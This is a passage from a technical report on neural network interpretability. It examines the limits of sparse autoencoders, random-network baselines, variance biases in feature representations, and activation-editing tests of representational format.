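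Smith also argues that finding more latents doesn't necessarily mean understanding more of the model. An SAE with a large dictionary might learn one latent for every combination of a colour and a shape, even if the model represents colours and shapes separately. In the extreme case, it could learn one latent for every example in its data.

The best reply from researchers who use SAEs is that a language model has many tasks, whereas the drawing model has one. A language model can describe animals, write code and translate Latin, but a given passage usually involves only one of these. The variables for a task may all be active together, but they are inactive during other tasks, so they are sparse across a broad sample of text. A limited dictionary also has few latents to spare for combinations of variables. If 16,000 latents have to cover 300 tasks, each task gets about 53, which is enough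 to give one to each of fifty variables but not to each of a thousand animals.

This is a good reason to expect SAEs to work better on varied text than on the drawing model, but the protection weakens as dictionaries grow or the text becomes narrower. Something similar to the giraffe problem also occurs in real language models, where Bhalla and colleagues found separate latents for cold weather and extreme heat instead of one temperature scale. Smith concludes that SAEs can show that a model represents something, but that a catalogue of latents isn't guaranteed to include everything important.

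One control is to compare tools that make different assumptions. Each SAE design favours concepts with a certain geometry, as Hindupur and colleagues argue, so agreement between two SAEs of the same design is weak evidence about format. In the drawing model, a search for the directions of greatest variance would show that all the animal latents lie in a fifty-dimensional space. Superposition could produce the same result, but the comparison would at least raise the possibility that the animals are combinations of fewer variables.

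Researchers can also remove the structure in question and repeat the measurement, as in the earlier experiment on the subspace of dense SAE latents.

### SAEs on untrained networks

A measurement can also give an impressive result on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of each model:

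- a version with random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a version with random weights except for the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back
- the original model as it was before training
- the trained model with a new random input vector for every occurrence of a token, so that even the same word had no consistent representation

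A language model then wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the explanations with the fuzzing test described earlier. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the untrained versions overlapped, while the version with inconsistent input vectors scored close to chance. The scores differed more in the smallest model. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of trained and untrained networks about equally well on several measures.

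These results make sense because a random network still receives structured text. The token "man" enters the network as the same vector every time, so a latent can learn to respond to that token alone. Such a latent is easy to explain and will do well on the test, although it reflects nothing the network learned.

A short calculation shows why random weights needn't destroy sparse structure. If an input is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where $D$ contains their directions and most entries of $z$ are zero, then multiplying by any weight matrix gives

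$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is exactly as sparse as before. Activation functions might even add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors or matched Gaussian noise through an untrained two-layer network, both became easier to describe with sparse codes. They do not determine which effect explains the results on transformers.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the latents in trained and untrained networks when they measured the entropy of each latent's activity across different tokens. This entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and about 2.1 for a latent that responds equally to eight. In trained models, it increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. It was generally lower in the randomised models, whose features did not become more complex with depth. Latents can therefore differ in kind even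 when their average scores are similar, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks.

#### Randomising the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE but left the language model intact. One version froze the dictionary directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder weights at theirs, so only the activation thresholds and the dictionary could adapt. A "soft-frozen" version let each dictionary direction move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

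The table shows results for two SAE designs, one per row, at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city without altering others.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing score | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

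Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for a fully trained SAE and 0.88 for a soft-frozen one. On a test of how well a single latent predicts a named concept, an SAE with random directions and a trained one both scored 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. With more than 73,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

The claim that these baselines match trained SAEs depends mostly on the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen SAE can learn a great deal. The strictly random versions were much worse at reconstruction.

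The editing scores also make random directions look better at editing than they were. The score averages success in changing the chosen fact and success in preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. Random directions exceed that level by at most about half as much as trained ones do. The experiments are convincing evidence that interpretability and probing scores aren't enough to validate a dictionary, but weaker evidence that training the dictionary achieves little.

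Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active. When all features were equally common, three of four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. In one, only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

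When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common. This test is hard because, by the formula given earlier for methods that search for the sparsest explanation, $k\log(m/k)$, 20 active features out of 3,200 need a width of roughly 100, which leaves no spare width. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the information was available, and the reconstruction scores did not reveal that the other designs had missed it.

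#### The limits of a random control

If a statistic has the same value in trained and random networks, that value isn't evidence that training produced a particular format. The trained network's latents may still be meaningful, because the same score can come from single-token latents in one network and abstract latents in the other.

If the statistic differs between the trained and random networks, training has changed something, but not necessarily the format. Weights often grow during training, which alone can change the size of the activations. Heap and colleagues therefore matched the random weights to the trained ones, and the matched models resembled the trained model more closely than the original untrained model did. An effect of training may also have little to do with the task. For example, the Adam optimiser produces extreme kurtosis in the residual stream, which would easily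 pass a random control.

The control is therefore most informative for a statistic clearly linked to computation, such as the sparsity of connections in the Jacobian SAE experiments.

### Equal importance, unequal variance

PCA, SAEs and many other tools give more weight to signals with more variance, but variance is not a reliable measure of importance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that equally important signals can differ greatly in variance.

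In the basic experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had to output two independent features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network computed both with perfect accuracy on new inputs. To produce either feature, the output layer only had to take a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations.

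Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one around 5%. The first two principal components, the directions of greatest variance, separated the inputs only by the easy feature. When the researchers kept just these two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature.

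The participation ratio can undercount features when their variances differ, even if the features affect the output equally. Suppose a layer stores one feature as +3 or −3 along one direction and an independent feature as +1 or −1 along a perpendicular direction. If each feature takes its two values equally often, the variances are 9 and 1, but output weights of ⅓ and 1 give the features equal effects on the output. The participation ratio is $10^2/(9^2 + 1^2)$, or about 1.2, so someone who treated it as a count of features would find only one of the two.

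#### Sources of the difference

Networks usually learn easy features first, so Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature before introducing the easy one. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the intermediate steps of a hard computation. For example, a network can compute XOR by combining a unit for "at least one input is on" with a unit for "both inputs are on". If the inputs are independent and each is on half the time, the XOR value explains only a third of the variance of the "at least one" unit, even though the unit is used only to compute XOR. The researchers therefore also counted variance that depended on any pattern of the hard feature's inputs. With this broader measure and early training on the hard feature, the gap disappeared and in some cases slightly reversed.

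Features present in 10% of the data also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Some of this difference follows from the definition of variance. An on/off signal has a variance of 0.09 if it is on 10% of the time and 0.25 if it is on half the time, so the rarer feature would explain 36% as much variance even if the network represented both at the same strength.

The bias affects sparsity as well as variance. Features that were harder to compute tended to have sparser representations, so a difference in activation density may reflect that difficulty instead of how often a feature occurs.

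No simple correction works for every network. Convolutional image networks represented colour more strongly than shape, while ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, favoured shape even though they learned colour first. With moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser, fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature. In transformers, a feature's variance also depended on its position in the output sequence.

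These differences also distort comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. So similarity kernels, which can't distinguish a local code from its rotation, can also miss a whole computation. A linear probe would find the hard feature in the layer before the output, but only if a researcher already knew to look for it.

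### Interventions that test a format

The most direct test of a format is to change the activations in a way that would have a different effect under that format than under others. Lampinen and colleagues did this with their easy and hard features. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the layer's typical activations when the feature was present and when it was absent. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference on every test input.

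If each feature has its own direction, moving along that direction should change the feature's label and leave the other alone. Moving along the easy direction did flip every easy label and no hard ones. Moving along the hard direction flipped every hard label, and it changed easy labels only when the change was extremely large. The hard feature also needed a smaller change, as its lower variance implies. In the example above, reversing the signal of size 3 requires a change of 6, while reversing the other requires 2.

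The same edit would fail on the highly distributed code from the start of this report, in which the colour is red when the two units are equal and blue when they differ. Red and blue objects have the same average vector, (½, ½), so the difference vector is zero. Changing the colour requires raising one unit for some objects and lowering one for others.

However, the edit is almost guaranteed to succeed in the layer before the output. The output is a weighted sum of that layer, so adding the layer's average difference between "present" and "absent" cases must change the output by its own average difference between them. Because the features are independent, the edit should also leave the other output nearly unchanged. The experiment confirms that the low-variance direction controls the hard label, but making the same edit in an earlier layer would be a stricter test of format.

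*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that editing activations along a subspace can change behaviour as intended even when the subspace does not correctly explain how the model works. Suppose coordinate $a$ is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The output depends on coordinate $b$, which is always 0 on normal inputs. A researcher tests the direction (1, 1) by taking an input at (1, 0) and replacing its component along that direction with the component from an input at (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1). The output changes because $b$ has moved, even though $b$ never carries the feature on normal inputs. Editing $a$ and $b$ separately would expose the mistake, as would checking whether normal inputs ever produce the edited vector.

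The risk is greater when researchers search for an edit that works. In the city test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a training procedure selects which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. With tens of thousands of latents, even random directions sometimes contain a usable combination. In a better test, researchers fix the edit in advance, predict its size and side effects, and compare it with an edit of the same size in a random direction.

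In the drawing model, a researcher could try to shorten only a giraffe's tail. If the later layers use fifty variables, the giraffe should be drawn with a shorter tail, and an edit half as large should shorten it less. If they use a separate direction for each animal, the same edit should make the picture less like a giraffe overall or mix in features of another animal.
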